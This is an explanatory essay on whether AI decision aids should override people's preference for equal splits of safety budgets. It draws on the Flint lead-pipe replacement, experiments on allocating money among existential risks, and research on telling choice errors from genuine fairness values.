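# Should AI decision aids override people's preference for sharing protection from risk equally?

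## What is in dispute and what an adviser can do about it

Governments and hospitals often have a fixed budget for protecting people from death or injury, and some now use decision aids to help divide it. A decision aid is software that recommends or ranks options for the person or body making the decision. From estimates of how much each use of the money would reduce the danger, an aid can calculate the survival-maximising allocation, which is the division of the budget with the highest estimated survival. That division is often lopsided. The stakeholders, meaning the people who bear the risk or pay to reduce it, may want something closer to an even split, with the same money or treatment for each hazard, group or person. They don't necessarily want exact equality. In the polls behind *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), the most common ideal for a three-part budget was 40/30/30.

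Flint, Michigan, had this argument over its water pipes. In 2014 a state-appointed manager switched the city's supply to the Flint River without the right corrosion controls, and lead leached into the drinking water from the service lines, the pipes that connect houses to the water main. Nobody knew which houses had lead lines. Volunteer computer scientists built a model that estimated each home's probability of having a lead line, chiefly from its age, value and location. According to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), crews who generally followed those estimates through 2017 inspected 8,833 homes and replaced the lines at 6,228 of them, about 70%.

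In 2018 a new contractor, AECOM, set the estimates aside. Mayor Karen Weaver asked it to dig in every ward and at every house on the blocks it selected. Residents had complained that crews worked on a neighbour's house and skipped theirs, and AECOM's project manager said the city did not want to explain to a councillor why a district had no work. Between January and August, crews found lead at 46 of the 1,220 homes where they dug in the Second Ward, and in 156 of 163 digs in the Fifth Ward. The share of digs that found lead fell to 15% for the year.

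Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, put a price on the difference. They worked on the model, so they had a stake in the comparison, but the excavation data are public. Contractors received $5,000 for replacing a line and $3,000 for a dig that led to no replacement. At a hit rate of r, each lead line removed costs 5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1) dollars, which is about $6,300 at 70% and $22,000 at 15%. In 2018 crews dug most in a precinct where 417 excavations found no lead, and they did not dig in the precinct with the highest predicted rate, 93%. The hit rate also fell partly because the 2017 crews had worked where lead was densest and the city had fewer lead lines than early estimates assumed.

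Flint's residents were divided. A community group, Concerned Pastors for Social Action, complained through its lawyers that the city was digging holes instead of removing lead. The wish to dig everywhere came partly from concern for fairness between neighbours, partly from ward politics and partly from distrust. AECOM's manager doubted that people would trust a computer model's prediction that their pipe was copper. After a lawsuit, the city went back to the model. Crews removed the last known active lead line on 31 July 2026, according to *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone of completed lead* (2026), a notice from Michigan's environment department, EGLE. By then they had checked almost 32,000 properties and replaced roughly 11,600 lines. Many houses without lead were therefore inspected eventually, and the 2018 dispute was largely about who should wait.

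### Dividing among hazards and dividing among people

An uneven split in Flint put some households ahead of others, but not every safety budget works that way. Suppose a flood and a fire both threaten one town, and either could kill everyone in it. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) set out the arithmetic for such budgets in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*. Each hazard has a baseline survival, s, which is the probability of surviving it with no spending, and an addressability, a, which is how much that probability rises if the whole budget goes to it. If the benefit is proportional to the money, spending a share v of the budget on a hazard gives a survival probability of s + a × v. If the hazards are also independent, the probability of surviving them all is the product of the separate probabilities.

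Suppose the flood has a baseline survival of 60% and an addressability of 4 percentage points, and the fire has 70% and 28 points. Suppose also that there are two towns of 100 people, one exposed only to the flood and the other only to the fire, instead of one town facing both. The natural measure of survival for the two towns together is the expected number of survivors, which is the sum of everyone's individual chances of surviving.

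| Division of the budget | One town, both hazards: chance that everyone survives | Two towns: chance for each resident of the flood town | Two towns: chance for each resident of the fire town | Two towns: expected survivors out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on fire | 59% | 60% | 98% | 158 |
| Even split | 52% | 62% | 84% | 146 |
| All on flood | 45% | 64% | 70% | 134 |

In the single town, spending everything on the fire gives each resident a 59% chance of living, against 52% under the even split. A resident who prefers the even split is choosing a lower chance for everybody, including themselves. There can be reasons for that, such as doubt about the estimates, but unfairness to a person is not one of them, because no resident ends up with a worse chance than a neighbour. (In experiments, Elga and colleagues found that people do divide such budgets more evenly than the arithmetic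 supports.)

In the two towns, the same decision leaves the flood town's position unchanged, and its residents can reasonably object. Moving to the even split reduces the expected number of survivors by 12 and narrows the gap between the towns from 38 points to 22. A person's equality weight is the largest number of expected survivors they would give up for a stated gain in equality. Someone who would give up 12 survivors for this narrowing, but no more, has an equality weight of 12 survivors for 16 points.

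Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, explain why the change from one group to two should matter morally. They imagine two ten-year-olds, Albert and Bob, both with badly impaired sight, and a stranger who can stop a natural course of events or let it run. Suppose letting it run gives Albert a 50% chance of full sight and a 50% chance of somewhat worse sight. The stranger can then justify doing nothing by telling Albert that the gamble was in his own interest. Now suppose the odds and amounts are the same, but the gain would go to Bob while the loss would still fall on Albert. The stranger can then only tell Albert that he bore the risk for Bob's sake. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey conclude that it can be acceptable to risk a loss to Albert for his own gain but wrong to risk the same loss for an equal gain to Bob. A utilitarian, who adds up expected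 well-being regardless of whose it is, has to treat the two gambles alike. The same disagreement applies to the flood town and the fire town.

Real budgets seldom divide protection only among hazards or only among people. A flood is more dangerous to people in basements than to people on the third floor, so dividing a budget among hazards can also divide it among people. A designer has to find out who faces which hazards before using the one-town column.

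### Equal spending, equal chances, equal results

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients, each of whom will live if given the dose and die otherwise. If a doctor tosses a coin to decide who gets it, each patient has a one-half chance of survival. This is ex ante equality, which is equality in people's chances before the outcome is known. After the toss, one patient lives and the other dies, so there is no ex post equality, which is equality in what people end up with. The only way to achieve ex post equality is to give the dose to neither patient, in which case both die. If the doctor picks a patient instead of tossing a coin, the chances of survival are 1 and 0, so there is no ex ante equality either.

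Both the coin toss and the doctor's pick produce exactly one survivor, so an aid that compares survival figures will score them equally, though many people think the coin toss is better. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) use a kidney version of the example in *Fairness and risk attitudes* and call this judgement Diamond Fairness, after a 1967 argument by the economist Peter Diamond. Where one patient has a stronger claim, a hospital could hold a weighted lottery, which gives everyone with a claim a chance, and those with stronger claims a larger one.

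People do not consistently prefer one kind of equality. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which the most common pattern was to choose the option with fair chances before the draw and then switch to the one with fair results after it. Anyone surveying the public for a decision aid should expect answers to depend on when the question is asked.

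Two other preferences, risk equity and catastrophe aversion, can look like a preference for even splits. In *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021) imagine one unit of harm that must fall on somebody in a group of 100. It could fall on Bob for certain, on Bob or Chloe by coin toss, on one of three people, or on anyone by a lottery in which each person runs a 1% risk. The expected harm is the same in every case. If the harm is death, preferring the full lottery is an example of risk equity, which means wanting individuals' probabilities of death to be closer together when the expected number of deaths stays the same. Catastrophe aversion is a dislike of many deaths happening at once. Someone with this preference would rather accept one certain death than a 1% chance that all 100 people die together, even though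 the expected number of deaths is one in both cases.

Heidari and colleagues also suggest that some of these preferences may come from misperceiving probabilities. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, and this alone can make one spread of risk feel better than another. Some policy experts think it foolish to base policy on such misperceptions, while others would count as a benefit the peace of mind that people get from protection against imaginary risks.

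Even when people clearly want to be fair, "treat everyone the same" is ambiguous. Culyer (2015), in *Efficiency, Equity and Equality in Health and Health Care*, points out that equal resources typically lead to unequal health, and that equal health requires unequal resources. Equal spending on the two towns likewise leaves their chances 22 points apart, and the split that brings their chances closest gives all the money to the flood town. In Flint, dividing the digging equally showed many Second Ward households that their pipes were safe, while Fifth Ward households still had lead pipes.

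### What an aid can do with the preference

A designer who knows that stakeholders want a more even split than the calculation supports can respond in five ways, ranging from weakest to strongest.

1. Report its cost. The aid shows the even split beside the survival-maximising allocation, with the survival figure for each. The modellers in *Design of Targeted Community-Based Resource Allocation in the Presence of Vaccine Hesitancy* (2024) produced the material for such a report. They solved their problem once for the fewest expected deaths and three more times with rules for equitable or equal distribution, and equal distribution gave the most deaths.
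2. Recommend against it. The aid puts the survival-maximising allocation first and gives reasons. An official still has to adopt it.
3. Set a default against it. The survival-maximising allocation takes effect unless an official steps in.
4. Omit it from the objective, the quantity that the software maximises. Officials receive options sorted by survival alone and may never learn what a more even one would have looked like.
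5. Decide without asking. The money follows the calculation, and nobody consults the stakeholders.

An aid overrides stakeholders' preference when it replaces what they prefer with what it calculates. Defaults, omissions and automatic decisions all do this, because the calculated allocation takes effect without anyone having considered the preference and rejected it. An official can undo a default, but the even split then happens only if someone acts to restore it. A cost report or a recommendation leaves the preference for the decision-maker to consider. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because a recommendation that officials follow every time works much like a default.

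The objection to overriding depends on who gains from it. In the single town, the aid sets aside the preference of the same people it makes safer, so the objection is paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. In the two towns, the flood town loses out so that people elsewhere can live, and its residents will complain of unfairness instead. In either case, residents may also object that nobody asked them. This objection concerns procedural legitimacy, which depends on how people reached a decision, whatever its result. An official may also be unsure whether equality between the towns matters at all. Better flood data will not remove this moral uncertainty, because the doubt is about which moral view is correct and not about the facts.

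### Why the objective already takes a side

A designer who leaves fairness to the officials still has to make a choice about it, because the software has to maximise something. Suppose there is one course of treatment and three patients. Treatment would raise Ann's chance of survival from 10% to 20%, Ben's from 40% to 80% and Cara's from 85% to 95%. Ann would be treated under a rule that favours the most vulnerable, and Cara under one that favours the highest final chance of survival. Ben comes first under survival benefit, which *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* (2026) defines as the contrast between a person's expected survival with and without treatment. Treating Ben also gives the most expected survivors, but that settles the matter only for someone who has already decided that only the number of survivors counts.

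All three rules appear in applied research. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers on allocation algorithms and found that vulnerability was the most common criterion in healthcare and disaster response, while final outcome was the most common in organ transplantation. Only 32% of the papers justified their objective with an ethical reason, experts' preferences or guidelines. Building in an even split would not be neutral either, because in Flint it would have overruled the Concerned Pastors.

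These choices already affect people. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) lists housing for homeless people, organs for transplant and food donations among the goods that AI increasingly helps to allocate. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (Boehmer and Kreisel, 2026) describes ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that runs mobile health programmes for new mothers and can make only a limited number of calls each week to keep them engaged. ARMMAN gives priority to mothers with low engagement, rather than sharing the calls in proportion to the size of each demographic group, so that engagement ends up level across the groups.

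Boehmer and Kreisel note that most research on fair allocation judges the shares people receive without regard to where they started. The Fairer Scotland Duty, by contrast, requires certain public bodies to consider how their decisions could reduce inequalities of outcome. An agency under that duty could install an aid that its makers accurately describe as fair but that measures shares instead of the outcomes the agency must consider.

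## Check whether an even split across hazards is a mistake

When the same people face every hazard, fairness between them is no reason to split protection evenly. Someone who still wants an even split may have another good reason, or may have misjudged which split is safest. A decision aid can check for misjudgement because, once the estimates are in place, it can calculate the split that maximises survival (the "best split"). In this section, "survival" means the chance of getting through every hazard, which is also the chance that everyone lives.

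### How to find the best split

Suppose an epidemic, a dam failure and a chemical leak threaten a town. The hazards are independent, and any of them could kill everybody. As with the flood and the fire, the chance of surviving each one is s + a × v, so the chance of surviving all three is

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃),

where the budget shares, v₁ to v₃, add up to 1.

| Hazard | Baseline survival, s | Addressability, a | Ratio, s/a | Best share of the budget |
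|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.875 |
| Dam failure | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Chemical leak | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 0 |

Because the formula multiplies the three probabilities, an extra percentage point raises the overall chance of survival more when it goes to a hazard people are less likely to survive. Going from 50% to 51% on the epidemic multiplies the town's overall chance by 1.02, while going from 90% to 91% on the leak multiplies it by only 1.011. Elga and colleagues give a more extreme case, with two catastrophes that people would survive with probabilities of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the overall chance 3.6% (9% of 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2% (4% of 80%).

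We should therefore compare hazards by the proportional gain in survival from the first small amount of money spent on each, which is proportional to a/s. Elga and colleagues rank hazards by the inverse, s/a, which they call complacency. A hazard with low complacency is a strong candidate for the next dollar, either because spending raises survival a lot (high a) or because survival is low to begin with (low s).

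The ratio rises as money goes in. Once a hazard has received a share v, its survival is s + a × v, and dividing that by a gives s/a + v. A slice of the budget therefore raises the ratio by the size of the slice, whichever hazard receives it. This makes the best split easy to work out by hand:

1. Put the hazards in order of s/a, lowest first. Here the order is epidemic, dam failure, leak.
2. Give money to the first hazard until its ratio equals the second hazard's. The epidemic needs 0.75 of the budget to go from 1.25 to 2.
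3. Divide further money equally between those two until they reach the third ratio or the money runs out. The remaining 0.25 gives each of them 0.125, and both ratios finish at 2.125.
4. Carry on in the same way if there are more hazards and more money. The leak's ratio of 18 is far out of reach, so the leak gets nothing.

The same rule can be written as a formula. If k hazards receive money, each gets 1/k plus the average ratio of those k hazards, minus its own ratio. The right k is the largest number for which the last hazard's share is positive. With k = 2, the average ratio is 1.625, so the epidemic gets 0.5 + 1.625 − 1.25 = 0.875 and the dam gets 0.5 + 1.625 − 2 = 0.125. With k = 3, the leak's share would be negative. Elga and colleagues prove that no other allocation does as well, provided that benefits are proportional to spending, the hazards are independent and the budget is too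 small to remove any hazard completely.

| Split (epidemic / dam / leak) | Chance of surviving all three |
|---|---|
| No spending | 27.0% |
| One third each | 40.6% |
| Half / half / nothing | 47.3% |
| Everything on the epidemic | 48.6% |
| 0.875 / 0.125 / nothing | 48.8% |

The even split leaves the town 8.1 percentage points worse off than the best split, mostly because it spends money on the leak. Dividing the money equally between the other two hazards recovers 6.6 of those points, and fine-tuning recovers the remaining 1.5. Residents can learn more from an aid that shows this breakdown than from one that shows only the best split.

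Equal spending is also a poor way to achieve equal safety. Suppose all three hazards had an addressability of 0.30, with baseline survival of 40%, 50% and 60%. When addressability is the same everywhere, equalizing the ratios also equalizes the survival probabilities of the hazards that receive money. The best split is two thirds, one third and nothing, which gives the town a 60% chance of surviving each hazard. The even split gives 50%, 60% and 70%, so the gaps are as wide as before. Someone who wants the town equally safe from every hazard should therefore want unequal spending. The even split lowers overall survival only slightly here, from 21.6% to 21.0%, so an aid should report the size of the loss as well as the best split.

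### How people divide such budgets

In late 2023 and early 2024, Elga and colleagues gave problems of this kind to American adults recruited online. The analysis covers 2,072 people in two experiments. Each participant played the director of an organisation that works on existential risks (dangers that could wipe out humanity) and divided an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. The researchers built 120 tasks whose best splits ranged from nearly even to very lopsided. In the first experiment, 783 people each did six tasks, chosen at random.

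The researchers used entropy to measure how evenly people divided the money. With three hazards, it runs from 0, when one hazard gets everything, to about 1.10, when each gets a third. The best splits had a mean entropy of 0.83, which is about the entropy of a 68/22/10 split. The participants' splits had a mean of 1.03, which is the entropy of a 50/30/20 split. Participants did favour some hazards over others, but less strongly than they should have.

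They also responded to the two numbers differently. People gave more money to hazards with higher addressability, as they should, but paid too little attention to baseline survival. Elga and colleagues describe this with a simple heuristic model, in which each hazard gets a score:

score = β_a × (its share of the total addressability) − β_s × (its share of the total baseline survival).

The softmax formula turns the scores into budget shares by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. The weights that best fitted people's choices were 2.39 for addressability and 0.97 for baseline survival. Fitting the same model to the best splits gave weights of 2.98 and 3.63, so people gave slightly too little weight to addressability and far too little to baseline survival. The heuristic model correlated with the average choices at 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the best splits.

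For the town, the fitted model predicts a split of roughly 51% on the epidemic, 35% on the dam and 14% on the leak. That gives 45.1% survival, about halfway between the results of the even split and the best one. So a typical participant would probably have done better than someone who split evenly, and an aid that assumed people split exactly evenly would overstate their error.

Participants did not put everything on the hazard with the highest addressability. This counts against the idea that they may have misread the task and tried to maximise the sum of the three survival probabilities instead of the product, since that allocation would have maximised the sum.

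The second experiment presented the numbers in two new ways. One group saw everything as chances of avoiding a disaster, including the chance if the whole budget went to that disaster. Another group also saw the factor by which full funding would multiply that chance, which contains the same information as s/a. For the town, the factors would be 1.8 for the epidemic, 1.5 for the dam and 1.06 for the leak. Neither presentation helped. Choices correlated strongly with those in the first experiment (0.83 and 0.90), and the fitted weight on baseline survival fell to 0.34 and 0.40. The multiplying factors seem to have confused people, since 59% of that group failed an attention check that about a third had failed in the other conditions. The researchers also report that average allocations did not differ between presentations, but they could not have differed, because the three shares in every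 task add up to 1 and so always average one third.

The researchers asked participants to minimise the chance that any disaster occurred, so a split that was too even was an error whatever the reason for it. The experiments cannot establish that reason, and Elga and colleagues describe it as unclear even though participants typed out their explanations. Some participants may have found the arithmetic too hard, doubted the stated effects of spending, or felt uneasy about spending nothing to prevent one of the catastrophes. They also earned a flat fee, so a careless answer did not reduce their pay. Fairness between people is an unlikely motive, because extinction would kill everyone and no split could share that risk more equally. Because the researchers set the goal, the results are weak evidence of which goal the same people would choose as residents of a real town.

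### Worst first, and something for everything

Those experiments suggest that people neglect the hazards they are least likely to survive. Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022) report what looks like the opposite in *The Worst-First Heuristic*. Their participants entered lotteries that paid a small bonus only if two independent events both happened. If the chances are 20% and 40%, raising the first by 15 points is worth as much as raising the second by 30, because either change brings the overall chance to 14%. In the first study, participants could improve one of the two chances by repeatedly typing a pair of letters. They agreed to do so 59% of the time when typing raised the chance of the less likely event, and 49% of the time when it raised the chance of the more likely one, although the effort and the benefit were the same.

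In a second study, improving the more likely event was worth more, but people still chose to do so less often. The tendency also appeared among 67 managers who read about a self-driving car project that needed two technologies to succeed, 87% of whom chose to help the technology that was further behind. Lewis and colleagues conclude that people judge an improvement mainly by what it does for the biggest obstacle.

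The two sets of results conflict. In the lottery with chances of 20% and 40%, the heuristic that Elga and colleagues fitted would favour the 40% event, because its possible improvement is twice as large. The conflict may arise partly because participants in the lottery studies accepted or refused a single improvement or chose between two, whereas Elga's participants divided a sum of money. Someone dividing money can regard the worst hazard as the most urgent and still give something to each of the others.

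Participants' attention may matter too. Lewis and colleagues excluded many people for rushing or for failing comprehension questions, and in the second study they kept 248 of the roughly 600 they had set out to recruit. The excluded participants often favoured whichever improvement was larger in percentage points instead, which is closer to what Elga and colleagues observed. Neither team ran both tasks on the same people, so this remains a guess. Because the findings conflict, designers can't rely on a standard correction. An aid that always nudged money towards the most dangerous hazard would improve some users' decisions and worsen others'. That rule is correct when addressability is equal, as in the 40%, 50% and 60% example, but badly wrong when money can hardly reduce the worst hazard.

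Benartzi and Thaler (2001), in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans*, found that some employees follow a "1/n strategy", dividing their contributions equally among the funds their plan offers. An employee who does this puts 80% into shares if the plan has four share funds and one bond fund, but only 20% if it has one share fund and four bond funds. An even split of a safety budget likewise depends on how the hazards are listed. If flooding is one of three hazards and an official divides it into river flooding and coastal flooding, its share of the budget rises from a third to a half, even though the danger from flooding hasn't changed.

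Spreading money evenly works reasonably well for pensions, but it can be a mistake in the town. Investors spread money partly so that a loss in one fund need not ruin them, and holding several funds does reduce that risk. In the town, any one failure kills everyone, so money spent on preventing the leak does not help if the epidemic comes.

Chat models can also favor round numbers. *One Size Fits None* (2026) tested chat models that gave investment advice and found that, without web search, between 89% and 100% of the percentages they recommended were multiples of 5. With web search, the share fell to between 63% and 69% for the GPT-5.4 family, which has since been superseded. Rounding itself does little harm. A 90/10/0 split gives the town 48.8% survival, the same as the exact answer to one decimal place. But a round figure may be a plausible guess rather than a calculated result. A designer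 who uses a chat model to talk to residents should have separate code compute the split and its survival figure.

### Good reasons to spread the money

The calculations so far assume that the last dollar spent on a hazard does as much good as the first. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic in most settings. The first vaccination centre in a town will usually reach more people than the tenth. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?* uses an economic model that assumes diminishing returns. If the best budget in that model spends something on every risk, the last dollar must do the same amount of good on each, since otherwise moving money between them would do more good.

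If the town's figures stay the same but the benefit grows with the square root of the share, a quarter of the budget buys half of the full effect. The best split is then about 62% on the epidemic, 37% on the dam and 1% on the leak, with 57.7% survival. The even split gives 52.5%, which is about 5 points lower, compared with 8 points lower in the proportional model. Under these assumptions, a resident who wants to fund more than one hazard is right. But the best split, which makes the last dollar equally useful on every hazard, is still far from even, and the leak should get almost nothing.

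Uncertainty about the estimates is another reason to spread protection across hazards, but a weaker one than it seems. If the errors for different hazards are independent, the expected chance of survival is the product of the average figures, so the split that is best for the averages is best overall, however wide the uncertainty. The best split can change if the errors are linked, or if the aim is something other than the best average result. For example, an official might reasonably want protection against a bad surprise.

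Suppose the epidemic programme works a quarter as well as expected, so its addressability is 0.10 instead of 0.40.

| Split (epidemic / dam / leak) | Survival if the estimate is right | Survival if epidemic addressability is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.875 / 0.125 / nothing | 48.8% | 33.7% |
| Half / half / nothing | 47.3% | 37.1% |
| One third each | 40.6% | 34.2% |

The original best split now narrowly comes last. The even three-way split overtakes it when the epidemic's true addressability is below about 0.12, less than a third of the estimate. Dividing the money equally between the epidemic and the dam loses 1.5 points if the estimate is right and gains more than 3 if it is this badly wrong. It also beats the three-way split in both columns. Caution is therefore a reason to spread money among the hazards whose order is in doubt, but not to pay for the leak unless someone also doubts the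 leak's figures. An aid can run this calculation for any estimate that residents distrust and show them how wrong it would have to be for their preferred split to come out ahead.

The size of the risks also matters. The experimental tasks drew baseline survival from between 1% and 99%, and many of the situations were desperate. In an exchange with Elga on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Vasco Grilo pointed out that the example used to illustrate the research began with a survival chance below 0.1%. Grilo thought the real chance of avoiding near-term extinction was close to 100%. When every risk is small, the total benefit of reducing them is close to the sum of the separate benefits, because the products of several small numbers hardly matter.

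Elga agreed and gave figures. If survival is 90% for one risk and 99% for another, adding a small amount to the first raises overall survival 10% more than adding the same amount to the second. If the first figure is 80%, the advantage is about 24%. So neglecting baseline survival, the mistake that stood out in the experiments, does little harm when survival is already above 90%.

Small risks support an even split only in some cases. If baseline survival is 97%, 98% and 99% for three hazards, and the whole budget would add 0.6 points to any one of them, the best split and the even split both give 94.69% overall survival, so there is no reason to argue with residents who prefer the even one. If the possible gains are instead 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 points, an even split achieves only about two thirds of the possible risk reduction. Grilo concluded that, leaving diminishing returns aside, all the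 money should go where it reduces risk most per dollar. Small risks weaken the case for treating the worst hazard first, but not the case for considering how much the money can reduce each hazard.

### Telling an error from a value

If a resident divides the town's budget into thirds and none of these reasons explains the choice, the most direct check is to show them both survival figures, 40.6% for the even split and 48.8% for the best one, and see whether they still choose the even split.

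Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran a careful version of this check for choices among lotteries. They first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, such as choosing A over C if they prefer A to B and B to C. An adopted rule could then be used to make a choice for the participant, with real money at stake. People adopted the standard rules about 85% of the time but deliberately unreasonable versions only about 10% of the time, so they were not just agreeing with whatever the researchers offered. Participants then chose among lotteries. When a choice broke a rule they had adopted, the researchers showed them both, and they could change either, both or neither.

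People changed the choice to fit the rule in 47% of these conflicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as a sign that they saw the choice as a mistake. People gave up the rule in 13% of the conflicts, and in just over a third they kept both the rule and the choice that broke it.

For the town, the resident's goal takes the place of the rule. The aid should ask what the budget is for before it asks for a split. If the resident wants the best chance of surviving every hazard, the later figures can show a conflict between the split and that goal. If the aid asks afterwards, the resident may invent a goal to defend the split. The aid should also stay neutral when it offers the resident a chance to revise. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that the main ways of running such tests all involve some "education" or "preaching". A screen that labels one split "optimal"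 and the other "inefficient" is preaching, and a resident who switches may only be deferring to the software. In a shorter online version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to bring their choices into line with the rule. They may have corrected more slips or been more willing to go along with the rule.

A resident who keeps the even split after seeing the survival figures of 40.6% and 48.8% has passed one check for error, which is some evidence that the choice reflects a value, but not proof. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, the person's own aims and a perfect ability to calculate would choose something else. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, they compared three ways of detecting such choices. The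 established way is to look for misunderstood facts, and showing a survival figure is a check of this kind. The method was sound when it found a misunderstanding, but it missed a substantial share of objectively improvable choices, since people can know all the facts and still fail to pick the option that suits them best.

The other two methods did worse. One treats low confidence as a sign of error, but people often reported low confidence because the outcome depended on luck or because the options seemed about equally good. In the other, pattern matching, the analyst finds a similar task with a right answer, shows that people get it wrong in the same way, and infers that the original choice was also an error. Bernheim and colleagues found that much of the apparent matching came from people who had misunderstood the similar task, and that little remained among those who had understood it.

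Participants in the existential-risk experiments divided their budgets too evenly. That is a good reason to check whether residents have made a similar mistake, but it doesn't show that they have. An official who dismissed residents' wishes on that basis would be relying on a resemblance between the two cases. Bernheim and colleagues add that wrongly calling a choice improvable is a more serious error than missing an improvable one, particularly when the finding would justify overruling people.

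Some people also keep a preference because of how it feels, rather than because of a miscalculation or a principle. Wang, Baum and Critcher (2023), in *Needing Everything (or Just One Thing) to Go Right*, asked people to imagine being an entrepreneur who needed a yes from every investor they approached. They could ask a few investors for large amounts or many investors for small ones, and were told that the overall chance of success was the same. Participants leaned towards many small requests, averaging 4.63 on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was neutral, and expected to feel more confident at each step that way. Spreading the requests added steps without lowering the overall chance of success, so the result is only a loose parallel to funding more hazards when doing so lowers survival. But a resident might keep the even split because it is reassuring to know that somebody is working on each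 danger. The resident can be asked directly whether that reassurance is worth giving up 8 points of survival.

The way an aid shows the totals can also affect the result. In one of the lottery studies, Lewis and colleagues displayed the overall chance beside each improvement, and people still favoured the less likely event by about 5 percentage points. In another, when people chose which event to improve, 64% chose the less likely one. When they chose between the two complete lotteries that would result, 50% chose the one that improved the less likely event, which shows no bias. The aid should therefore have the resident compare whole allocations, each with its total survival, instead of describing what money would do against each hazard in turn. Elga and colleagues recommend this format but did not test it.

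| After comparing the two allocations, the resident | Most likely explanation | What the aid should do |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the best split | The even split was an error by the resident's own standard | Record the new choice |
| Disputes an estimate, or expects returns to diminish | A disagreement about facts | Recalculate with the resident's figures |
| Accepts the lower survival for the sake of something else | A value | Record what it is and how much survival the resident would give up for it |
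| Keeps both the even split and the goal of best survival | Unclear | List the hazards differently and ask again |

The last row needs the most care, since more than a third of the conflicts in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment ended that way. Relisting the hazards can help. The aid could divide "dam failure" into two dams with the same total danger. If the resident then gives a quarter of the budget to each of the four lines, the split depends on how the hazards are listed, which few people would defend as a principle once they noticed it. If the resident keeps the dams' combined share at a third, the preference is at least about the hazards themselves, and the aid should keep treating it as a possible value.

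Sometimes the resident's explanation will show that the aid has used the wrong calculation. A resident who says that the dam threatens only the families living below it has not made a mistake about survival. If that is true, dividing the budget across hazards also divides protection among people, as it did between the two towns.

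## Find out how much people value equality between persons

An official who divides a protection budget among people has to ask how many expected survivors those people would give up for a more equal division. Researchers usually study this by offering a choice in which the more equal option saves fewer lives.

Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, asked people how to spend a fixed budget on screening a low-risk population for colon cancer. The budget could buy a cheap test for everyone, which would save 1,000 lives, or a better, more expensive test for half of them, which would save 1,100. Among prospective jurors, 56% chose the cheap test for everyone, as did 53% of medical ethicists and 41% of experts in medical decision making, who often carry out cost-effectiveness analyses.

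Most people who chose the cheap test gave equity as their reason. Fewer said that offering a test to only half the population was politically unfeasible, or that 100 extra lives were too few to justify doing so. The political answer is a prediction about how other people would react, so a decision aid should not record it as a measure of how much the person values equality.

The cheap test equalises treatment, since everybody gets the same test. But a fair draw for the better test would satisfy ex ante equality at least as well. In a population of one million, the cheap test gives each person a 0.10% chance that screening will save their life. The better test gives 0.22% to the half who get it and nothing to the rest. If officials drew that half by lot, everyone would have a 0.11% chance before the draw, which is equal and also higher. The cheap test does not bring ex post equality either,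 because some people still die of cancers that it fails to catch in time.

People may focus on treatment because it is the part of the problem they can see. Exley and Kessler (2018), in *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed*, ran experiments with over 3,300 people in which payoffs had several components that were easy to add up. Many participants applied their idea of fairness to one component and ignored the total, and their choices depended on which component it was. A juror who considers who gets tested but not who survives may be doing something similar.

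### When "everyone" becomes 90%

Ubel (2000), in *Are preferences for equity over efficiency in health care allocation "all or nothing"?*, tested whether the preference lasts when neither test can be given to everybody. Physicians from an online network and prospective jurors in Philadelphia each received one of three versions of the question, about people enrolled in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for low-income people. The tests still saved 1,000 and 1,100 lives, and only the share of people they could cover changed.

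| Cheap test reaches | Better test reaches | Physicians choosing the cheap test | Public choosing the cheap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 59% | 56% |
| 50% | 25% | 26% | 27% |
| 90% | 40% | 38% | 28% |

In the last row, the cheap test reaches 90% of the population and the better test reaches 40%. The gap is 50 percentage points, the same as when they reach 100% and 50%. Someone who simply valued each additional person tested would have no reason to switch, yet public support for the cheap test fell by half.

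People could still be acting on a principle. If a programme covers everyone, nobody has to choose whom to exclude and nobody can complain of being passed over. If the cheap test covers only 90% of people, it loses both advantages. But people may also be responding to the word "all" without thinking about what happens to anyone.

Ubel, Baron and Asch (2001), in *Preference for Equity As a Framing Effect*, gave each participant several scenarios and varied the coverage, the order of the questions and whether the enrollees lived in the same state or in different ones. Support for equity was again stronger when the wider programme covered the whole population than when it covered half, and it varied significantly with how they framed the situation. But who counts as "everyone" depends on where the boundary is drawn. A test for every enrollee in Pennsylvania is also a test for a small fraction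 of enrollees in the United States. Someone who would choose the cheap test under the first description and the better test under the second needs a reason why the state border matters. There may be one, such as the state paying for the test. Without one, the choice has the same weakness as a safety budget that changes when somebody relists the hazards.

The 56% result is real but hard to extrapolate from. A designer can't use it to work out how much people would give up to cover each additional person. It suggests that many people especially value leaving nobody out, and that a smaller group, perhaps a quarter, prefers wider coverage even when some people must go without. In the follow-up, most of those who chose the cheap test gave equal treatment as their reason.

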